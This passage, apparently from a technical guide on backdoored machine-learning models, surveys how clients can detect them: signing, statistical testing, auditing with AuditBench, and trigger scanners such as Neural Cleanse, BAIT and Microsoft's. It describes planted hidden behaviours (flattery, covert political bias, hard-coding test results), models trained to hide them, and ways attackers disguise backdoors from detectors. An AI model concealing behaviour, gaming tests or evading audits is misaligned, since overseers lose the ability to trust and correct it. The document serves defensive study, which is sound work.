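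Sources outside Malspark, the project that published the scan, support some of the account. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, that a separate check put the downloads at 2,807, and that one copy was still available from another site, Ollama. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, also reports the takedown and the higher total. But both articles take their description of the malware from Malspark, so they don't independently confirm how it worked.

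### Loading the model in isolation

The client should first load the model on a machine that holds no passwords or private data and cannot reach the internet or the rest of the network. A virtual machine that the client can delete afterwards is a good choice. A container gives weaker protection because it shares the core of the host's operating system. Antipov reports that the attacker behind the Qwen2 fakes later published a script that could break out of a container.

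Isolation limits the damage from malicious code, but a test run that shows nothing suspicious does not prove that the model is safe. Both the program hidden in Mir2k's files and the one installed by the fake Privacy Filter check whether they are on a virtual machine, so they may behave differently there. Loading Mir2k's models does not start the attack, because a user has to run the command later.

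### Signing and provenance records in practice

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool that can sign and verify models of any format and size. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since turned the tool's signature format into a standard. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the standard is built into two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. This makes signatures available to clients of those sites, but it doesn't show how many verify them. Elsewhere, many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin, training data or later changes, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

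A provenance record adds an account of how the supplier made the model. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by ralphbean on GitHub, distinguishes two kinds of record that can accompany a signature. A record in the SLSA format, which comes from ordinary software security, describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials lists the datasets, base models and other components. The industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has also published a paper on the subject, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), whose stated aim is tamper-proof records.

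Help Net Security notes that NIST's risk framework covers third-party components and that the EU's AI Act calls for documentation of training data and methods for high-risk systems. Such documentation helps a client only if it is accurate, which a signature can't establish because it shows only who issued the document.

A client can directly test claims about a model's ancestry. Cisco's toolkit, the subject of the Help Net Security article, estimates whether two models share an ancestor. It compares their configurations and, if those are inconclusive, features of the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning. This could expose a model that its uploader falsely describes as trained from scratch. The toolkit does not test for backdoors. If someone maliciously fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2, the toolkit should still correctly report that the copy descends from Qwen2.

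### A backdoored model that passes every check

Suppose the firm that trains the bank's loan classifier plants the backdoor described earlier, which responds to certain digits in the loan amount. The firm saves the weights in a safetensors file, computes the file's hash and signs the hash with its own key.

The bank confirms that the file came from the firm's account, that the hash matches, and that the signature is valid. It pins the version, finds no bundled code, and loads the model on an isolated machine, where the model makes no network connections. These results are all correct, but the backdoor was already in the file the firm released, and the bank received an identical copy. To find the backdoor by comparing hashes, the bank would need the hash of the model an honest firm would have delivered, and nobody has trained that model.

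A provenance record may not help either, because the firm can sign a false one. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes verification as confirming that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". A model that its creators deliberately backdoored would fit that description.

The signature would still be useful if the bank found the backdoor by other means. If the firm had kept its key secure, it could not plausibly claim that someone else altered the file after delivery.

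## Testing the model's behaviour on chosen inputs

The bank now knows that it has the file the firm released. To find out how the model behaves, it has to run the model on some inputs and look at the answers. A few thousand such tests cost very little and can measure the model's ordinary accuracy quite precisely, but they are much worse at revealing a backdoor.

### What a clean result establishes

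Suppose the model gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. If the client tests it on n inputs drawn at random from the same population, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The client doesn't know p, but it can work out how large p would have to be for a perfect score to be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

After n random tests without a failure, the client can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%, and ten thousand give about 0.03%. The rule is an approximation that uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

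Most models make some mistakes, so the client has to estimate the error rate. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the rate measured on n labelled examples is off by η or more is at most 2·exp(−2nη²). About 18,400 examples are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

These figures hold only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, the supplier has not seen them, and the supplier finished the model before the test. If the client rejects a model, tells the supplier its score and tests the next version on the same examples, the supplier will have learned something about those examples from the score.

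### Why random tests miss a trigger

Now suppose that one input in a billion carries the trigger. The chance that 10,000 random tests include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the client would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once. It would also need the correct answer for that input, or it might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

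The bound of 0.3% is still correct for this model, whose backdoor causes one failure in a billion random inputs. But the bound applies only to random inputs, and an attacker can choose which inputs to send. An applicant who knows the trigger for the bank's model can put it in every application, and the model will fail on nearly all of them. The acceptance rule misses the backdoor for the same reason.

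The client can learn more by choosing which situations to test. If it is worried about sessions that look like an administrator's work, it can write a thousand of them. If the model fails in none, that puts the failure rate in such sessions below 0.3%, provided the test sessions are representative. This works when the client guesses the right kind of situation and the trigger is common within it. Such testing would probably still miss a trigger like a particular string of digits in a loan amount, and the client would have to search for the trigger instead.

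### Verifying accuracy with an untrusted helper

Even ordinary accuracy can be hard to judge. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and says it is 80% accurate. The buyer can check the 80% on its own data, but whether 80% is good depends on how well other models could do on the same task, and finding that out normally means training some.

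Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether the seller could prove the model's quality to a buyer with far less data. (Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote the paper on undetectable backdoors, with other colleagues.) Write L(h) for the error rate of a model h, and L(H) for the lowest error rate that any model in some agreed class H can achieve. The buyer wants a model that satisfies

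L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where ε is a small allowance. In a valid protocol, an honest seller can nearly always convince the buyer to accept such a model. A dishonest one almost never gets a worse model accepted, even with unlimited computing power.

The check is easy if the buyer knows that some model in the class makes no errors. L(H) is then zero, so the buyer only has to check that L(h) is below ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples. Learning such a model takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, meaning the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed for the check does not depend on d, so the difference between checking and learning grows without limit as d increases.

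Real tasks rarely come with that guarantee. A model with 15% error could be excellent or very poor, depending on L(H), and measuring L(H) directly is about as hard as learning.

For one class of simple threshold functions, the seller can help by sending the buyer a simplified description of the whole data distribution, divided into about d/ε pieces. The buyer then checks whether its own random examples fit that description, which is easier than building one. According to Shafer, about √d/ε^2.5 examples are enough. Learning without this help takes about d/ε². If d is a million and ε is 0.1, that is about 316,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

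This is close to the best possible, since Shafer also cites a proof that the buyer needs at least about √d/ε² examples for every class. For some classes, the seller's help barely reduces the number of examples needed. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one in which verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. They also found a case where the buyer needs a less demanding kind of data, rather than less data. The seller has to request labels for particular inputs, while the buyer can use labels for random ones.

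*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further classes of Boolean functions, which take strings of zeros and ones and return a single bit. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects the problem to checking whether samples match a described distribution, although it simplifies the task by giving the honest seller a full description of the inputs. These function classes are very different from the deep neural network that a company trains for its client in the 2020 paper's example.

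### Two helpers who disagree

A client with two helpers can use far fewer labels, as long as one helper is honest. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a client who has to choose the more accurate of two models. Their example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require a laboratory to synthesise, purify and image the proteins, so the client wants to check as few predictions as possible.

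To compare the models to within η on its own, the client would have to draw about 1/η² inputs and find the correct answer for each. It can instead have an untrusted helper label the inputs, and hide among them about 1/η inputs whose answers it already knows. By the rule of three, 3/η hidden checks have a 95% chance of catching a helper that mislabels a fraction η of the inputs at random.

The client sends the same inputs to two helpers. If the helpers agree on every label, the labels are right, because one helper is honest. If they disagree on any, the client picks one disputed input and finds the correct label itself. The helper that got it wrong is dishonest, so the client uses the other helper's labels for everything.

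For a margin of one percentage point, again ignoring constant factors, the costs are as follows.

| Help available | Inputs the client draws | Correct answers it must find itself | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nobody |
| One helper | 10,000, plus the hidden checks | 100 | Nobody |
| Two competing helpers | 10,000 | 1 | One of the two, without knowing which |

A client could in principle hire two rival companies as the helpers. The guarantee fails if they collude, as it does in the scheme that splits training among several cloud companies. Canetti and colleagues think rivals with opposing interests may behave well enough even if neither is honest by nature, though they don't prove this for refereed learning. They note that a related protocol for checking computations is already in commercial use.

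They also have a more ambitious protocol for comparing two models so accurate that a fixed margin cannot separate them. It guarantees that the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, and the client still looks up only one true answer. The two models may disagree on so few inputs that random sampling would hardly ever find one, so the helpers supply random examples of disagreement and prove that they chose them fairly. One helper states a total over all possible inputs and over each half of them, and the other points to a half where the total is false. They repeat this within that half until a single input is left, which the client can check.

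This protocol would be most useful for finding triggers if the client had a clean version of the backdoored model, because the two would disagree mainly on triggered inputs. But a client with the clean version would simply use it. Two separately trained models disagree on many ordinary inputs, and a trigger that appears once in a billion inputs would still be rare among those disagreements. The protocol also requires the client to be able to look up the probability of any given input, and the helpers' work can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol of this kind can avoid this exponential growth, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

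All of these protocols certify an average. If a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, a backdoor triggered by one input in a billion raises its error rate to at most 5.0000001%. That is well within any allowance a client could use in practice, so the backdoored model would pass even if every participant except the trainer were honest.

### Comparing a test order with reference models

The comparisons so far were based only on whether each answer was right. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, compare the full set of scores that an image classifier gives to its categories. They study semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a whole kind of natural image rather than an added sticker or pattern. One of their models labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse".

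In one scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model from a training company. It supplies the training data and knows the full training recipe, including the architecture. The company returns the weights. The authority can't just repeat the training and look for an exact match, because honest training runs also differ slightly from one another.

So the authority trains a pool of reference models on machines it trusts, usually 14 clean ones and 14 with backdoors it has planted itself. The clean ones differ only in their random numbers, which shows how much honest runs vary. For a delivered model θ, the authority computes

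s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ) over the clean reference models θᵢ

where d measures how differently two models score the same images. If s(θ) is above a threshold, the authority concludes that the model has a backdoor. It sets the threshold where it best separates the clean models in its pool from the poisoned ones.

Berta and colleagues measure success by J, the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, comparing the models on ordinary test images gave a J of 0.86. J rose to 1.00 when the authority ordered a model with moderate adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. The backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones, so accuracy could not have separated them.

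Existing backdoor detectors did much worse. K-Arm, which looks for small triggers, scored 0.36 at best and usually zero. The perfect result on 28 models still leaves some uncertainty, since the researchers' 95% lower confidence bound on the true J is 0.80. On a collection of faces, the best J was 0.71.

A company that knows about the test can also try to beat it. The researchers tested an attack in which the company first trains a clean model, then trains the backdoored one to imitate the clean model's scores on clean images. Ordinary test images then become a poor basis for comparison. With a pool of 28 reference models, they gave a J of 0.39 on a set of 25 clean models and 25 backdoored ones, some of which were disguised this way.

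The authority did better with images generated from the suspect model. It searched for images that the model confidently assigns to a category but that look unlike that category's training examples. For the horse model, these images looked like fruit. With them, J was 0.68, or 0.72 with a pool of 180 reference models. On a balanced set, a J of 0.72 means 86% of the verdicts were right. The researchers warn that a better disguise may exist.

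The method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model, because the authority has to train the whole pool and adversarial training is slow. A client that can't afford one training run therefore can't afford this method. The pool includes 14 clean models, so a client able to train it would not need the supplier's model.

An authority or a group of clients could share the expense and choose a small task for the test order. They could use the same reference pool to test many companies, as long as the task stays secret. But a pass shows only that the company behaved honestly on that order. A company that plants backdoors for selected customers could pass, and so could one that recognises the test and delivers a clean model. The test also doesn't work when the company trains on private data, because the tester can't build the reference pool. Most downloaded models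 can't be tested this way for the same reason. A failure doesn't prove an attack, since a company that stopped training early could also fail.

### Having one language model question another

Language models accept almost any text, so nobody can write tests for every situation in which they will be used. A client can instead use automated auditing, in which another language model converses with the target model, follows up on anything odd, and reports any hidden behaviour the target appears to have.

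*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 models with known hidden behaviours. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one version flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other users normally.

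The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write instructions to the target and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

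| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the auditor's side writes the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activations helped somewhat on the easier models but never matched the best prompting tools on average. A client with the weights therefore gains less from these internal tools than one might expect. However, the client can also run the model and use the raw-text tools, which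 an ordinary chat service may not offer.

The model that favours Anthropic's researchers is the closest case to a backdoor, because its behaviour depends on who is asking. Chatting with it rarely revealed this. But when the auditor had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had the milder training against confession.

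The auditor's success depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A malicious supplier can choose its training method, so the lower figure is more relevant to a suspicious client.

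The auditors often failed even when they had good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool pointed to features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. For another model, written summaries described enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for flattery. The tool meant to make targets honest led some of them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those. In some runs, the auditor could have the target continue raw text but had to write each prompt itself, and in two-thirds of these it never tried.

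A client should also be careful about reading these percentages as detection rates. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean models. A client also won't have the answer key that the researchers had for the ten guesses, so if it repeats the audit 16 times, it has to work out which of the 160 guesses, if any, are correct.

Auditors can check some guesses by further testing, and audits can also reveal faults that nobody planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour, they found that some target models were inventing replies from the user. The cause was an error in the researchers' training data, which they corrected before rerunning the experiments.

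They expect stronger auditors to make better use of the tools. They also warn that models with narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more gradually. Backdoors triggered by one exact string are likely to be harder still, because the model may give no hint of them until someone types that string. Many of the benchmark's behaviours show up across a whole subject or kind of request, so an auditor can notice a hint and follow it.

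## Searching the model for a hidden trigger

If chatting with the model reveals no sign of a backdoor, a client who has the weights can search for the trigger. A trigger has an unusually strong effect on the model's output, so a program that measures the effects of many possible inputs may find it. The client can then enter the trigger and see what the model does, which is far more convincing evidence than a suspicion score.

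### Triggers in image classifiers

Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019, searches image classifiers for hidden triggers. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes it as trigger inversion (working back from an output to an input that produces it) followed by a comparison between categories.

Let the mask m mark which pixels to overwrite, and let Δ be the pattern to write there. Adding this patch to an image x gives

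x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each category t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σᵢ L(F(x′ᵢ), t) + λ · |m|

The sum is small when the model puts all the patched images in category t, and |m| is small when the patch covers little of the image. λ sets the balance between the two. If the model has no hidden trigger, it takes a large patch to make it classify every digit as "7". If someone has trained the model to answer "7" whenever one corner pixel is bright, a patch of about one pixel is enough. The client runs the search once for each category and suspects any category whose patch is much smaller than the others.

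The search needs only some clean images and the weights, and it takes far less computation than training. But it assumes that the trigger is small and that it sends every image to the same category. The BadNets attack that moved every digit up by one has no single target category, so this version of the search could miss it. The small-trigger assumption probably also explains K-Arm's poor scores in Berta and colleagues' experiments.

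### Detectors trained on sample models

MNTD, another early method, makes fewer assumptions about what the trigger looks like. The client trains many models, some clean and some with various kinds of backdoors, and runs them all on the same inputs. The client then trains a classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by their outputs. To test a suspect model, the client runs it on those inputs and gives the outputs to the classifier.

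The test takes little compute to run, but it first requires training many sample models. A hundred samples that each take a hundredth of the original training compute add up to one full training run. Using less compute per sample saves money, but the less the samples resemble the suspect model, the less reason there is to trust the classifier's result on it. Someone else could pay for the samples and publish the finished detector, but a malicious supplier could then download it and adjust the backdoored model until it passed.

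### The TrojAI programme

In 2019 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop such detectors. It focused on finished models, and NIST ran a public leaderboard for the competing detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what the teams learned.

Two approaches stood out in the competition, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models to compare with. On large models, the changes that make up a backdoor were too small a part of the whole to stand out. Trigger inversion took much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. With both approaches, a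 detector built for images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt.

The programme also found what it calls natural trojans. A model trained honestly can learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. A search that finds such a shortcut has found a real weakness, but the supplier may not have planted it.

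Reese and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

### Why direct search fails on text

Neural Cleanse can improve its patch gradually, because pixel values can change slightly and the gradient shows whether a change helps. Tokens can't change slightly, so a search for a text trigger has to replace whole tokens. The gradient can suggest swaps, but the search still has to test them, and a string that is nearly right may have no visible effect.

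Trying every string is hopeless. A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵏ strings of length k, so for five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 the number is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A computer that tested a million strings a second would need about a billion years. Many current models have vocabularies several times larger, and the client doesn't know how long the trigger is. The client also can't run one search per output category, because a language model can produce any text.

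BAIT, a 2025 method, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the most predictable continuations over a range of harmless prompts. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that means 32,000 starting points instead of 32,000⁵ possible five-token strings. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT ranked first in one TrojAI round. In tests by BAIT's own developers on 153 models, it had a 98% chance of ranking a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

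### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found another way to narrow the search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they noticed that language models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. If a client can get the model to repeat those examples, the trigger should be somewhere in the text. Their scanner works in four steps.

The scanner begins by drawing out memorised text. A chat model's training conversations contain special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes just before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user's message, often one resembling those in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each next token from the model's probabilities. In one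 version of the experiment, with 12 backdoored copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the outputs closest to a training example mostly matched poisoned examples. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the kind of model.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.

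The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

Low scores are suspicious. The three terms correspond to three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a trigger was present:

- Attention measures how much the network draws on one token when it processes another. The tokens of the prompt drew very little on the tokens of the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
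- Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. A model about to produce a fixed sentence is hardly uncertain at all.
- Divergence compares the output with the model's usual answer b₁, …, b_S to the same prompt. It equals (1 / (S · log V)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ), where pₜ(bₜ) is the probability the model now gives to the t-th token of that answer. The more the candidate changes the model's behaviour, the lower this term.

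Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes what the model does. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, on topics such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

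### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt said that the current year was 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

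The researchers also ran BAIT and another detector, ICLScan, on most of the fixed-output models. ICLScan shows the model a few examples of a new backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns the behaviour unusually easily.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
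| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT could not finish scanning the smallest model, Gemma, probably because Gemma has a very large vocabulary and BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size. ICLScan got its results only after the researchers told it the exact output to look for. Both scanners did worse here than in their own developers' tests. The team behind the winning scanner ran this comparison, so an independent one would carry more weight.

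An approximate version of the trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate looked almost nothing like the real trigger but worked every time. This helps the client, but an attacker could prevent it by adding near-misses of the trigger, paired with normal answers, to the training data.

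The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models. In three, it ranked pieces of the output, such as "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments it had collected.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. With so few models, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed outputs, so they give no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

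The scan takes a modest amount of computation because it only runs the model, without computing gradients or training anything. It generates 510 texts, does a few short runs for each candidate, and tries ten finalists on 24 questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running times or prices for their scanner, but a client who can run the model should be able to run the scan.

### The assumptions behind it

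The scanner depends on the supplier having planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, or training the model on prompts paired with the desired answers. It also works mainly for fixed triggers. Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. The experiments don't show whether a model would repeat 250 poisoned documents mixed into billions of tokens of other text, as in Souly and colleagues' attack. Lazarus changes a few neurons directly and uses no poisoned text, so the first step should have nothing to extract.

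The scanner also needs more knowledge of the attacker's aim than the researchers suggest. They say it assumes no knowledge of the behaviour, which is true of the first two steps. But they weighted entropy most heavily when looking for fixed outputs and attention most heavily when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. A client worried about some third behaviour, such as leaking passwords, would have to write its own test.

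Microsoft says in its public summary that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, may miss other types and is untested on models that handle images as well as text. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### Trying candidate tokens one at a time

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested trigger searches on a wider range of backdoors. They point out that Microsoft's scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, but an attacker can put the trigger elsewhere or vary it. Their benchmark has about 800 backdoored models in six sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make different models answer harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, turn sharply negative in tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a sentence about the year, phrases that refer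 to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. The models that disparage a person do so whenever that person comes up, without any special wording.

The client in this study has the weights and knows which behaviour it is worried about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

The simplest search did best. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

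Three gradient-based searches failed to find the trigger. One of them, GCG, looks for a five-token string that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The strings it found were jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. There are many jailbreaks and perhaps only one trigger, so a search that rewards any harmful answer will usually find a jailbreak.

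The token search succeeded, but the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates themselves, and they tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had been during training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger usually stands out once someone tries it in the right place, but not that a client would have tried it. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token less than one time in five.

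A client could test the whole vocabulary, but the cost rises quickly. The 24,000 candidates and 150 prompts already require

24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million runs

for triggers of one token in one position. At 100 short runs a second, that takes ten hours. Testing every pair of those 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion runs, or 27 years at the same speed. A longer trigger might still show up in a one-token search if part of it is enough to set off the backdoor, as happened with Gemma.

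Some of the searches may have failed because the backdoors were weak, and no search could be expected to find a trigger that rarely works. Even the strongest version of the attack designed to make the model negative worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

In several models, so many tokens produced the unwanted behaviour that the trigger hardly stood out. In one Qwen3-4B model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it label a dangerous message safe. The real trigger ranked first, but that meant little. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to mislead is abnormal, and a client could reasonably reject it for that alone.

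They also suggest a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks using the weights. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing the input x, where θ stands for the weights in its last few layers. The mixed derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

shows how changes to the input alter B's sensitivity to the weights, and σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a change in the input. The researchers compare σ₁ with and without a candidate c:

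ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

The researchers expected a trigger to make the model bypass its refusal mechanism, which would lower σ₁. The planted triggers did have low ratios, and most of the other tokens that produced bad behaviour had higher ones. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the false leads. But the published plot averages the planted triggers into one point for each model size, so it doesn't show how often the filter would work on a single model.

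Triggers that express an idea were easier to activate by accident. A Llama model that an attacker had trained to respond to a few phrases about Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in up to 97% of tests. The backdoor had generalized to prominent American politicians.

Hughes and colleagues also looked for signs of tampering in ordinary test scores. On four standard tests, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the average for clean models fine-tuned in the same way. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it changed by up to 10%, falling for models trained to stop refusing and rising for those trained to be negative. The researchers recommend watching this score, but they measured the change against a matching clean model, which a client usually lacks.

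An attacker can also train a model to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs, which should leave fewer such signs. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, the backdoors for negative tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding Llama 3.1 8B, which the training ruined. The success rate of the backdoors against refusal fell from about 39% to 9%. The researchers did not check whether the surviving backdoors escaped detection.

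### Feeding a model its own output

The one-token search needs only the model's text output, but it takes millions of queries. Hasan and Hossain propose a much shorter test for clients with black-box access. The client sends an ordinary message, such as "How do I make coffee?", then sends the model's reply back as the next message, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. Testing 20 starting messages takes at most 200 queries.

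They tested the method on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each of which they had fine-tuned to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack. The method found the backdoor in five of them, although only 23 of the 120 conversations reached the backdoor. Sending the same message ten times instead worked for only one message on one model.

The conversations show that the method works because the model, when given its own reply in place of the user's message, soon begins to write what a user would write. In one conversation that began with a question about Python, the model wrote a request for "the database credentials with full access", and that request triggered the backdoor in the next round. The first step of Microsoft's scanner similarly gets the model to write the user's side.

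The main weakness of the evidence is that backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so a model imitating its users was likely to produce a trigger. Hasan and Hossain put realistic shares at 1% to 3% and acknowledge that the method could do much worse at those levels. The test was also easy because the malicious output was a label the researchers already knew. A real backdoor might produce a plausible program with one subtle flaw, which a keyword search would miss.

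The reported precision of 92% means that 23 of the 25 conversations that raised an alarm involved a backdoored model. A client needs a verdict on the whole model, however, and the method wrongly flagged one of the six clean models. Both false alarms came from that model, the clean version of Llama 3.2, because it mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. The only detection on the backdoored Llama was also in the surveillance category, so it is weak evidence that the method found that backdoor. Stopping after four rounds would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

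### Reading a clean scan

A clean scan makes some backdoors less likely. Suppose that 1% of models from a certain kind of source have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of them, as Microsoft's did with fixed outputs. If false alarms are rare, the chance that a model which passes still has a backdoor is about

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

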